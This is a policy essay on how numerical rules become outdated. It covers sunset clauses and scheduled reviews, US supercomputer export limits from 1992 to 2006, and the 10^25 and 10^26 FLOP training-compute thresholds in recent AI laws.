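Many regulators combine the types by setting a goal and publishing one detailed method that they will accept as proof of meeting it. Lawyers call this a deemed-to-comply route or a safe harbour. New Zealand's acceptable solutions are an example. A small builder can follow the published method, while a large firm with its own engineers can develop a new one. The regulator can often revise the published method without amending the law, so this arrangement should age better than a purely prescriptive rule.

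The optional published method can become the rule in practice. Suppose a builder finds a new way to seal windows that saves $200 per house, but proving that it meets the goal would cost her $20,000 in tests and expert reports. If she builds ten houses a year, she would need ten years to recover that cost, and the council might still refuse. She will therefore use the published method even if she knows it is worse. If most builders do the same, inspectors get little experience of judging anything else, and alternatives become even harder to get approved. The law then sets a goal, but almost everyone follows a prescriptive document, so an outdated document has nearly the same effect as an outdated rule.

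Coglianese and colleagues noted this risk in 2002. Small firms often want a code of practice that tells them what to do, and such codes are usually written in the prescriptive form that performance-based rules were meant to replace. Nobody seems to have measured how often firms use the optional route, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A regulator could find out by counting how many approvals rely on the published method. If nearly all do, the method needs the same scheduled reviews as a prescriptive rule.

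A related problem arises when regulators cannot measure a hazard directly. A nuclear plant's operator has to use a computer model to show that the plant is safe, and if the regulator prescribes the modelling method in detail, the operator loses much of its freedom. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's account of a similar change in diesel engine regulation, where EPA added so many layers of testing requirements that engine makers now employ teams of engineers to comply with them.

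New Zealand had the opposite problem, because the published route covered too little. According to an opinion piece in Building Today, a trade magazine, the original acceptable solution for outside walls barely dealt with three types of cladding and did not usefully cover windows. Its drafters expected architects to design anything more complicated from the code's performance statements. Many builders therefore had no official method for the walls they were building, and councils had little guidance for judging the alternatives. The writer adds that not one leaky building complied with the code. That may well be true, but officials approved thousands of these buildings, so it is a weak defence of the system.

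### When a plain prescriptive rule is better

Prescriptive rules suit hazards that are rare but disastrous. Nobody can safely test how a full theatre would fare in a real fire. Engineers can model how a fire would spread, but May reports that critics doubt the models, partly because nobody can predict how people will behave. A participant in the 2002 workshop also warned of "legitimate self-delusion", meaning firms interpreting their own models too favourably. Fire codes, by contrast, grew out of disasters such as the 1903 fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which killed 602 people. The workshop report suggests preferring design standards when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well.

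A performance-based fire rule would also force officials to decide how many deaths are acceptable. In a survey of officials who help write building codes, only 20 per cent were comfortable putting a number on this. A prescriptive rule lets them avoid the question, which makes the rule easier to adopt but harder to evaluate later.

Another reason to use prescriptive rules is that small firms can have trouble complying with goals alone. Decker found that when regulators set only goals, some small firms do too much and others too little, and an industry of consultants develops to advise them. Some firms also take the move away from detailed rules as a sign that enforcement will be lax. He lists other situations in which UK regulators still rely mainly on detailed rules, such as when a whole industry has bad habits that need to change quickly, or when one simple rule is the cheapest way to get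 the result.

Prescriptive rules can make people less careful. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential inquiry criticised the regulatory system for creating "rule-following automatons" and the training for paying too little attention to the principles of reactor safety. An operator who knows only the procedure may not know what to do in a situation its writers did not foresee.

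A regulator can allow new methods by adding an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that it works as well as the prescribed one. Montgomery and colleagues object that firms still face the cost and uncertainty of proving their case, and so innovate less than they would under a true performance-based rule. The clause also depends on somebody knowing how well the prescribed method works. An engineer can compare a new fire door with the old one by timing how long each resists a flame. A builder who wants to provide 20 parking spaces instead of 30 usually cannot make such a comparison, because a typical zoning code does not state how full the surrounding streets may become.

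## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and adjustable limits: how they work and their record

An equivalency clause helps a firm that can prove its own method works, but the outdated rule still applies to everyone else. Legislators who expect a rule to become outdated can include a way to change or end it in the original law. These mechanisms differ most in what happens to the rule if no one acts.

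### What happens when nobody acts

Suppose a city requires restaurants to have 10 parking spaces per 1,000 square feet and adds one of four devices to the ordinance. Nobody at the city then thinks about the rule for ten years.

| Device | What the ordinance provides | The rule after ten years of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The requirement expires after ten years unless the council renews it | Gone |
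| Scheduled review | Planners must re-examine the requirement within ten years | Still 10 |
| Index | The number rises and falls with car ownership | Whatever the formula gives |
| Delegated power | The planning director may change the number | Still 10 |

A sunset clause means that a rule's supporters need a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to end it, as they would under a permanent law. The Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, gives the early example of the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798, which contained a clause that ended the law with President John Adams's term.

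An index replaces the vote with arithmetic. If $L_0$ is the original limit and $M$ is some measure of the world that the limit should follow, the limit at time $t$ is:

$$L_t = L_0 \times \frac{M_t}{M_0}$$

Tax brackets that rise with consumer prices work this way. An index needs no reviewer, but it can go wrong without anyone noticing. If more people own cars while fewer drive to restaurants, the number rises when it should fall, yet it still looks up to date.

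Changing a rule through delegated power is quicker than a vote of the legislature, but whoever holds the power has to choose to use it. Legislators often attach conditions to the power, such as a duty to publish reasons or to wait before a change takes effect.

Two other devices change how a rule applies to one person without changing the rule. A waiver can exempt somebody who asks, like the builders in Columbus who wanted fewer parking spaces. A rebuttable presumption uses the rule's number to decide who has the burden of proof. For example, a restaurant with fewer than 10 spaces per 1,000 square feet would be presumed to have too few unless the owner showed otherwise, perhaps by counting cars at a similar restaurant. Both devices produce a record of successful requests, but the record is useful only if somebody counts them, and nobody in Columbus had a duty to do so.

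### State sunset laws since 1976

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. These laws put expiry dates on agencies and programmes more often than on single rules, so they are only indirect evidence about rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* reports that 36 states had some version by 1982. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), a survey by Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws, found that a third of the states that followed Colorado had already extended their laws to more agencies.

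Some states were already backing away from sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, and The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* lists another state that repealed its law in 1998. Nebraska has no sunset commission and leaves the evaluations to a legislative committee. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* dates the general loss of enthusiasm to the 1990s.

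Sunset laws disappointed mainly because legislatures renewed nearly everything. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a study of the research on these laws, concludes that legislatures mostly "rubber-stamped" expiring legislation and that the sunset movement did little to limit the growth of government. Reviews also take staff time and hearings, and a legislature that always renews gains little from them.

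Colorado kept its sunset law, and its procedure helps explain why the law still has some force. A standing state office, the Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform, reviews each regulatory function before its expiry date and recommends whether to continue it. The legislature must then pass a bill to keep the function. If no bill passes, an agency gets one year to wind up its work, while an advisory committee ends on the expiry date, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. The extra year makes expiry less drastic and therefore a more credible threat.

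Some independent evidence suggests that the office does serious work. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against unnecessary licensing, examined "sunrise" reports, which assess proposals to regulate an occupation for the first time. Its *Colorado Consistently Produces Some of the Nation's Strongest Sunrise Reports* rates the office's reports as highly rigorous, although state law demands little of them, and credits the office's history and culture for this. Colorado also produced more than twice as many reports as the next most active state. Because these reports reviewed proposed regulation, they provide little direct evidence of how well the office judges existing regulation.

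Texas also has a permanent reviewer, the Sunset Advisory Commission, with its own staff. The commission reports that the legislature has abolished or merged dozens of agencies since 1977 and that the savings far exceed the cost of the reviews. These are its own estimates, and the legislature might have closed some of those agencies anyway. According to the Archbridge Institute, research across the states is mixed on whether sunset laws work.

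### The reviews that section 610 requires

The US federal government has long used the other common device, the scheduled review. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires each agency to review, within ten years, any rule that has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small bodies. The agency must decide whether to keep, amend or rescind the rule. It must also announce its planned reviews each year so that the public can comment.

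Few of these reviews happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* attributes this to agencies' freedom to decide which rules count and to widespread confusion about what the section requires. The American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* reports that agencies had classed 219 of the 2,551 active rules on the government's regulatory agenda, less than 9 per cent, as affecting small bodies enough to fall under the section. An agency can avoid a review in ten years' time by deciding now that a rule's effects are small. The law also sets no date for a second review.

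Even when agencies announced reviews, their notices often failed to meet the legal requirements, according to *Regulatory Reform* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999) found that some notices announced reviews that were already over, when public comments could no longer affect them. Agencies also interpreted the duty differently. The Department of Transportation planned to check all its rules between 1998 and 2008, and *Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act*, a guide to good practice, confirms that compliance has varied widely among agencies.

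*Willful Blindness*, a law journal article written about 25 years after the duty began, accuses the agencies of ignoring Congress. It adds that when they did review a rule, they were far more likely to increase the burden on small entities than to reduce it. The reviews may still have been sound, since an honest review may find that an outdated safety rule is too weak. But Congress wrote the section to relieve small businesses, and an agency that reviews its own rules has little reason to find fault with them.

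If an agency misses the ten-year date, the rule stays in force unchanged. Regulators and the people who benefit from the rule therefore lose nothing from the delay, while a small business that dislikes the rule has to notice the missed review and complain.

### The dispute over temporary laws

Legal scholars disagree about whether legislators should write temporary laws. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary laws are understudied, given that they make up a significant part of what the US Congress passes. Supporters mainly argue that legislators know little about a new risk when they first act on it, and that an expiry date brings the subject back once they know more. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, applies this argument to financial regulation, which Congress often writes during a crisis and then rarely corrects.

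The public can also learn from a temporary law. Ayres, another law professor, adds that such a law can help even when nobody has anything to learn. People may be stuck in a habit they would all like to drop because nobody gains by dropping it first, and a short-lived rule can get everyone to change at once.

The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a related proposal by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make major statutes expire at regular intervals, so that Congress has to look at them again. They point out that when Congress is deadlocked, agencies keep using old statutes to deal with problems the drafters never considered.

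Kysar (2011), the most prominent critic of sunset clauses, argues in *Lasting Legislation* that legislatures should prefer permanent laws. She disputes that expiry dates give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also rejects the argument that making tax cuts temporary forces Congress to face their full cost. Official estimates count the cost of a permanent tax cut only for a fixed number of years, while a temporary one gets a new estimate at each renewal. Kysar replies that Congress has many ways around this, such as changing the baseline it measures costs against or exempting a measure from the rule that new costs need matching savings. Critics also object that every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to extract concessions, and that firms cannot plan around a law that may expire.

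Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, accept this for tax law but think Kysar extends it too far. The distinction matters because a tax break has a few beneficiaries who will pay to renew it, while a safety rule usually has firms that would gain if it lapsed and a public that hardly notices it. A sunset clause on a safety rule therefore helps the firms, which only have to delay the renewal vote.

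Much depends on how often legislators renew without thinking. Suppose a bad permanent law has a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year. On average it will last 50 years. If the same law expires every $n$ years and the legislature renews it each time with probability $r$, its average life is:

$$\text{average life} = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

A law with a five-year sunset and a 90 per cent chance of renewal at each vote also lasts 50 years on average, so the sunset has not shortened its life and the legislature has held nine extra votes. If the chance of renewal falls to 50 per cent, the average life is ten years. The same calculation applies to good laws, so a sunset clause is useful only if legislators are clearly less likely to renew bad laws than good ones.

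*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a reason to doubt that lawmakers renew temporary laws on their merits. In its model, renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return if the temporary law lapsed, and on whether a few key politicians could accept that policy. Those politicians may renew a poor law because the permanent policy is worse, or let a good one lapse because they find the permanent policy acceptable. Anyone drafting a sunset clause should therefore consider what the law will be once the temporary law expires.

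### US export limits on supercomputers

The closest precedent for the training-compute thresholds in AI laws is a limit on the speed of computers that American firms could sell abroad. US officials feared that fast computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons. They could not easily see what a foreign buyer did with a machine, so they used its speed as a proxy.

Supercomputer exports were easy to control at first because there were few of the machines, they were huge, and they needed constant help from the manufacturer. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control their sale. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes how these controls broke down once smaller machines could match supercomputers. Congress wrote a numerical definition of a supercomputer into law in 1988, and the Commerce Department replaced it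 with three new levels in 1990. The administration of the first President Bush then agreed with Japan on a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, date to 1992. MTOPS measures a machine's speed, unlike training compute, which measures the total work done.

By 1993 the 195 limit covered the ordinary desktop workstations that engineers used. President Clinton wanted to raise it to 2,000, but Japan would agree only to 1,500. In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in Tier 1 needed no licence. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had one limit for military buyers and a higher one for civilians. Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing.

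The table shows the limit that mattered most, which from 1996 was the Tier 3 limit. The figures for ordinary machines come mainly from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary computers of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Workstations exceeded it by 1993 |
| 1993 | 1,500 | |
| 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | By October 1999 one Motorola desktop chip reached 2,469, and a computer with eight Pentiums reached 8,983 |
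| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Makers expected computers with four and eight Pentiums to reach 6,250 and 12,251 by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for notice to the government, 20,000 civilian | Makers planned single chips above 5,000 by the end of the year |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters of uncontrolled computers had reached 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The level that unskilled people could reach by networking uncontrolled computers |
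| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular server with 32 processors reached 190,000; new desktops had 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |

GAO noticed that the 1999 limits were very close to the forecasts for Pentium machines. In practice, the government was informally indexing the limits, raising them to whatever chip makers expected to sell next.

### The waiting period

Congress had made such increases harder by writing the 2,000 limit into a statute. It did so after learning in 1997 that American computers had gone to Russia and China, possibly for use in their nuclear weapons programmes (Diamond, *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*, 1997). The statute required anyone selling a faster computer to a Tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department, and the seller needed a licence if any of several departments objected within ten days (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*).

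The President could raise the level, but first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, all the significant military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect US security. The new level took effect only after a waiting period, originally six months. Removing a country from Tier 3 took 120 days.

This affected Apple in 1999. Its Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, counted as a supercomputer because it used the Motorola chip, and Apple advertised it as one. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes a ban on sales to 50 countries, but Apple could sell to civilian buyers there if it gave notice and no department objected. Clinton had announced the higher limit in July, but the six months did not run out until the end of January 2000.

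Chips improved quickly during the wait. The White House (2000) calculated that the processors in ordinary personal computers had become eight times faster since the 1996 limits took effect, about 49 months earlier. At that rate, the improvement during a six-month wait is:

$$8^{6/49} \approx 1.29$$

So chips became about 29 per cent faster between the President's decision and the day it took effect. The levels for notifying the government were always behind:

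- The 6,500 level announced in July 1999 took effect at the end of January 2000, and on 1 February Clinton announced 12,500.
- The 12,500 level took effect on 14 August 2000, and on 30 August he announced 28,000.
- The 28,000 level was due in February 2001, and in January he announced 85,000.

Clinton asked Congress to shorten the wait to one month, according to a White House (2000) statement released with the February increase. Congress cut it to 60 days that October. At a White House briefing in January 2001, the chief of staff, John Podesta, said the Defense Department had chosen 85,000 as the level that relatively unskilled people could reach by networking uncontrolled computers. Over 60 days, chips would improve by about 9 per cent.

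The wait gave Congress time to object, as intended. But it applied equally to increases that let through a new class of machine and to those that merely stopped the law from catching desktop computers. The old level also kept creating work after it was replaced, because Commerce still had to inspect computers after delivery. By January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for machines no longer fast enough to control.

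The administration had also promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the Commerce agency in charge, repeated that commitment in its January 2001 rule. The administration kept the promise for a year and a half. The second President Bush raised the limit once, in January 2002, and it then stayed at 190,000 for four years. By then the limit was far above the performance of any desktop computer, so fewer companies had reason to complain.

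### Whether the increases were justified

GAO repeatedly criticised these increases. The President's July 1999 report covered foreign supply and military uses but left out the third subject, the effect on US security. It discussed the importance of a strong computer industry instead. According to the report, no limit could exclude military uses, because computers of every speed were used for them. The government therefore based the limit on what it could control, and treated any widely available computer as uncontrollable.

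This reasoning was partly circular. American firms dominated the world market, and GAO found less foreign competition than the report implied. Fast processors were widely available abroad partly because the United States allowed their export. The engineers' parking surveys had a similar flaw, since they measured demand under conditions the rules had helped create. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO had earlier reported two significant limitations in the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase.

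The circularity had limits, though, because a country could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled only single machines. An Indian computer centre that the US government had listed as a weapons risk was advertising its own cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Clusters were harder to run than to build, however, so a 70,000-MTOPS cluster was less useful than a supercomputer of the same rating.

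### Why the metric changed

Clusters were one reason to doubt the metric itself, and changes in chips added others. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor measure. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank recommended dropping it. Supporters replied that everybody understood it and nobody had a clearly better measure. The government raised the MTOPS limit five times between 1999 and 2002 and replaced the metric in 2006.

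The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overstated the ability of ordinary chips to do scientific work by as much as a factor of two, because it counted the short, low-precision operations they had begun to perform in large numbers for video and sound. The formula also ranked cheap collections of ordinary processors alongside vector supercomputers, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once and were much more valuable for weapons work.

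The replacement, called adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision operations and gives vector processors more weight:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the peak speed of processor $i$ in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The weight $w_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 teraflops and a machine built from ordinary processors reached at 2.5. The new metric concentrated the controls on specialised machines that buyers could not assemble themselves, but it did not solve the problem of clusters.

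Changing the unit took much longer than changing the number. The United States had to find a formula that did not require makers to reveal more trade secrets, and then persuade the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. They agreed in December 2005. The 1997 statute allowed the President to set a new "composite theoretical performance" level, the quantity that MTOPS measures, but McLoughlin and Fergusson thought a new metric might need Congress's approval. In the end the President sent Congress a report in February 2006, and the change took effect in April.

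Commerce kept the old MTOPS formula in its rules on some chips. It converted its lesser limits by finding a chip that matched each old number, calculating that chip's score under the new formula and rounding up. One of these limits, used in controls on countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, was 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, which was in nearly every American desktop computer by 1991. The limit became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. The aim may have been to embargo almost all computers, but that would not have required a numerical limit.

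### What the useful reviews had in common

Commerce raised the computer limits because it had staff working on export controls and because manufacturers lost sales whenever a limit fell behind the technology. Most parts of a regulation have nobody with a similar reason to update them. One clause in the export rules exempted sales of computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress, if the buyers were police, military or similar bodies in countries accused of supporting terrorism. From 1998 the main security controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, so the clause exempted nothing. Commerce raised the main limit several times but, as it admitted in 2006, "repeatedly overlooked" this one. Reviews prompted by complaints will miss numbers that nobody complains about, so reviewers need a list of every place where a number appears.

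Reviewers also need new data and the reasoning behind the old number. New data was easier to get for the computer limits than for parking minimums, because manufacturers published ratings for each new chip and the Defense Department ran its own tests. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not determine how officials had arrived at 0.75, because they had collected a great deal of information without recording how they got from it to the number. Commerce and Defense replied that their review had been rigorous. That may be true, but a later official could not repeat the calculation with newer data, which is the simplest way to tell whether a number is outdated.

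The same GAO report found that the new limit freed from licensing 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed, with conditions, since 2002. Defense answered that those machines were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer too old for Defense might still be useful to another country's weapons designers. The law required the President to assess this kind of question, but his report again did not. Defense considered a full list of military uses impractical, yet the agencies never asked Congress to change the requirement. The new limit took effect despite the incomplete report.

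Deadlines work only if missing them has a consequence that people cannot easily avoid. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind all these controls, had its own expiry date. It lapsed in August 1994 and again in August 2001, and each time the President kept the regulations in force by executive order, the second time under a law on economic emergencies. Because the controls survived each lapse, the deadline put little pressure on Congress to update the act.

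Congress repealed most of the Export Administration Act in 2018 but left the 1997 provision on computers in place, with its limit still written in MTOPS. In 2017, eleven years after the government stopped using MTOPS to control computer exports, President Trump delegated the job of writing the provision's reports to the Commerce Department.

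## Compute thresholds in the first AI laws

Legislators writing AI laws face a problem similar to that of the officials who limited computer exports, because nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do. Most use training compute as a proxy for capability, with a threshold of either $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP.

### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. No model on the market had used that much, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Biden told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, and the $10^{26}$ threshold applied until it did. The department had not finished when President Trump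 revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU set a threshold one-tenth as high in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold is a proxy for being near that level. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones.

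California's 2025 law, SB 53, returned to the $10^{26}$ threshold from Biden's order to define a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to decide what it wanted a threshold to achieve and design it accordingly. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers that also have at least $500 million in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In March 2026 the state dropped both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

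The same figure has reached Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a Great American AI Act (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The following month they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. A 2025 bill that would have put the Energy Department in charge of testing also used $10^{26}$. Its sponsors deliberately set the threshold high to exclude routine commercial AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

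| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What else decides who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | $10^{26}$ | Nothing on company size |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Developer may show that its model is weaker than the most advanced |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | $10^{26}$ | In California, strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue |
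| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $10^{26}$ | Main duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

The wording shows that American drafters copied the threshold from earlier texts. Biden's order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same phrase. Drafters working independently might all have chosen a round number like $10^{26}$, but they are unlikely to have all included integer operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also use the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

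The number could still be right, but the agreement between three states and a federal bill is no more evidence for $10^{26}$ than Biden's order was. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for that threshold.

### How many models exceed each line

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP by about the middle of 2025. The count is an estimate. If the developer has disclosed the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the training time, Epoch AI calculates the training compute from those figures. Otherwise, it estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

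The first model past $10^{26}$ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, so Biden's threshold had stood above every released model for only 16 months. Epoch AI projected from investment trends that a few models would exceed $10^{26}$ in 2025, roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number nearly doubling every year after 2027. It warned that this growth could make the threshold hard to use in regulation. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, puts the 2026 figure at more than ten. There seems to be no newer public count for either threshold.

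The Center for Data Innovation takes the projection as a sign that a threshold set for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. That is true of models, but the number of regulated firms should grow much more slowly because most of the duties fall on developers. A company that trains ten models above the threshold in a year still writes one safety framework, and a company with $40 million in revenue would be exempt from the main duties of the FRONTIER Act however many it trained. Nobody has published a forecast of the number of regulated firms.

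The threshold also excludes models that experts regard as frontier models. In March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, who advised the legislature, gave eight examples, including DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Both came out before Grok 3, so neither had crossed $10^{26}$. A few months later the legislature adopted a definition that excluded at least these two.

### Why training compute drifts as a proxy

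In 2023, training compute was a fairly good guide to what a model could do, because the most capable models had also taken the most compute to train. Several developments have since weakened this relationship.

Better algorithms are the most familiar reason a compute threshold becomes outdated. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a new model trained with just under $10^{26}$ FLOP is more capable each year, while the legal threshold stays the same.

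Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a design that divides a model into specialised parts makes a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements work this way, a single yearly rate of improvement measured on the biggest runs will overstate how quickly small developers catch up.

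A developer can also start from a model that somebody else has trained. Distillation transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one with a fraction of the computing. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, and pruning removes the parts that matter least, so that the model needs much less computing to run. If a company trains a large model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and someone else distils it with $10^{24}$, the distilled model uses a hundredth of California's threshold but may have most of the original's abilities. New York's law originally had a provision on distilled models that covered this case, but the amendment removed it.

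Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, raises the question of how to count training compute. Suppose a company takes an open model that took $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and adds $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Neither the company nor the original developer has reached the $10^{26}$ threshold alone, but their combined total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$. The FRONTIER Act adds up the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the new model counts as a frontier model.

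That rule stops developers from splitting a run into pieces, but it counts every operation equally. Using another $10^{24}$ FLOP to train the same open model on well-chosen tasks raises the total by less than 2 per cent, but may make the model far better at writing or attacking software.

The last development is the hardest for a training threshold to deal with. Models can do more computing when they answer a question, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, and anyone can check whether a solution works. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is:

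$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The model's FLOP count stays the same because it has had no further training. Breaking into a computer system is a problem of this kind, because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain is smaller.

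In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only $10^{24}$ if the model does enough extra computation when answering. None of the training thresholds he surveys in the EU, the US and the UK takes this extra computation into account. He cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list using more computation when answering as one of four ways for a developer to get a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model after training.

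This kind of computing is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of it happens after a model's release, when customers decide how many attempts to pay for, so a developer cannot know before training how much computing customers will use to run the model.

### Which way the number should move

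Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the three largest developers are above it. The largest training runs then grow fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability by two-thirds a year.

If the purpose is to cover only the few largest developers, the line has to rise with their runs. If the purpose is to cover every model that can do what a $10^{26}$ model could do when the law passed, the line has to fall. Writing $L_0$ for the original threshold, $g$ for the yearly growth of the largest runs and $a$ for the yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold after $t$ years should be:

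$$L_{\text{few developers}} = L_0 \, g^t \qquad\qquad L_{\text{same capability}} = \frac{L_0}{a^t}$$

After two years, a threshold meant to cover only the few largest developers would have to rise to $10^{26} \times 4^2 = 1.6 \times 10^{27}$, while one meant to cover the same capability would have to fall to $10^{26} / 3^2$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The two differ by a factor of 144, and the gap grows twelvefold every year. A legislature cannot say whether $10^{26}$ has become too high or too low until it decides which purpose the threshold serves.

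Current estimates support rates of roughly this size. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months (fourfold a year) and that it grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years (4.5-fold a year). Growth may be slowing, however. If computing capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year, the largest runs can keep growing fourfold only if developers devote a rising share of their chips to a single run.

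The estimates for efficiency are weaker. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch AI, puts the doubling time at six to twelve months, so the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of two to four each year.

| Purpose | Assumed yearly change | What $10^{26}$ must become after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same few developers | Largest runs grow 2.6-fold | $6.8 \times 10^{26}$ |
| | 4-fold | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ |
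| | 4.5-fold | $2.0 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Cover the same capability | Compute needed falls 2-fold | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| | 3-fold | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| | 4-fold | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

The rates change the size of the correction but not its direction. If Davidson is right about small runs, the lowest figures in the table are too low.

The same arithmetic applies to Biden's figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which has not changed in the three years since it was set. At the rates in the example, a threshold for the largest developers would now be $6.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and a threshold for the same capability would be about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Leading models now use about $10^{27}$ FLOP, so the higher threshold would again be above all of them, as $10^{26}$ was in October 2023.

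Ansari describes a technical defence of the EU threshold by Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising it from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ and reviewing it periodically. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold once would not help for long.

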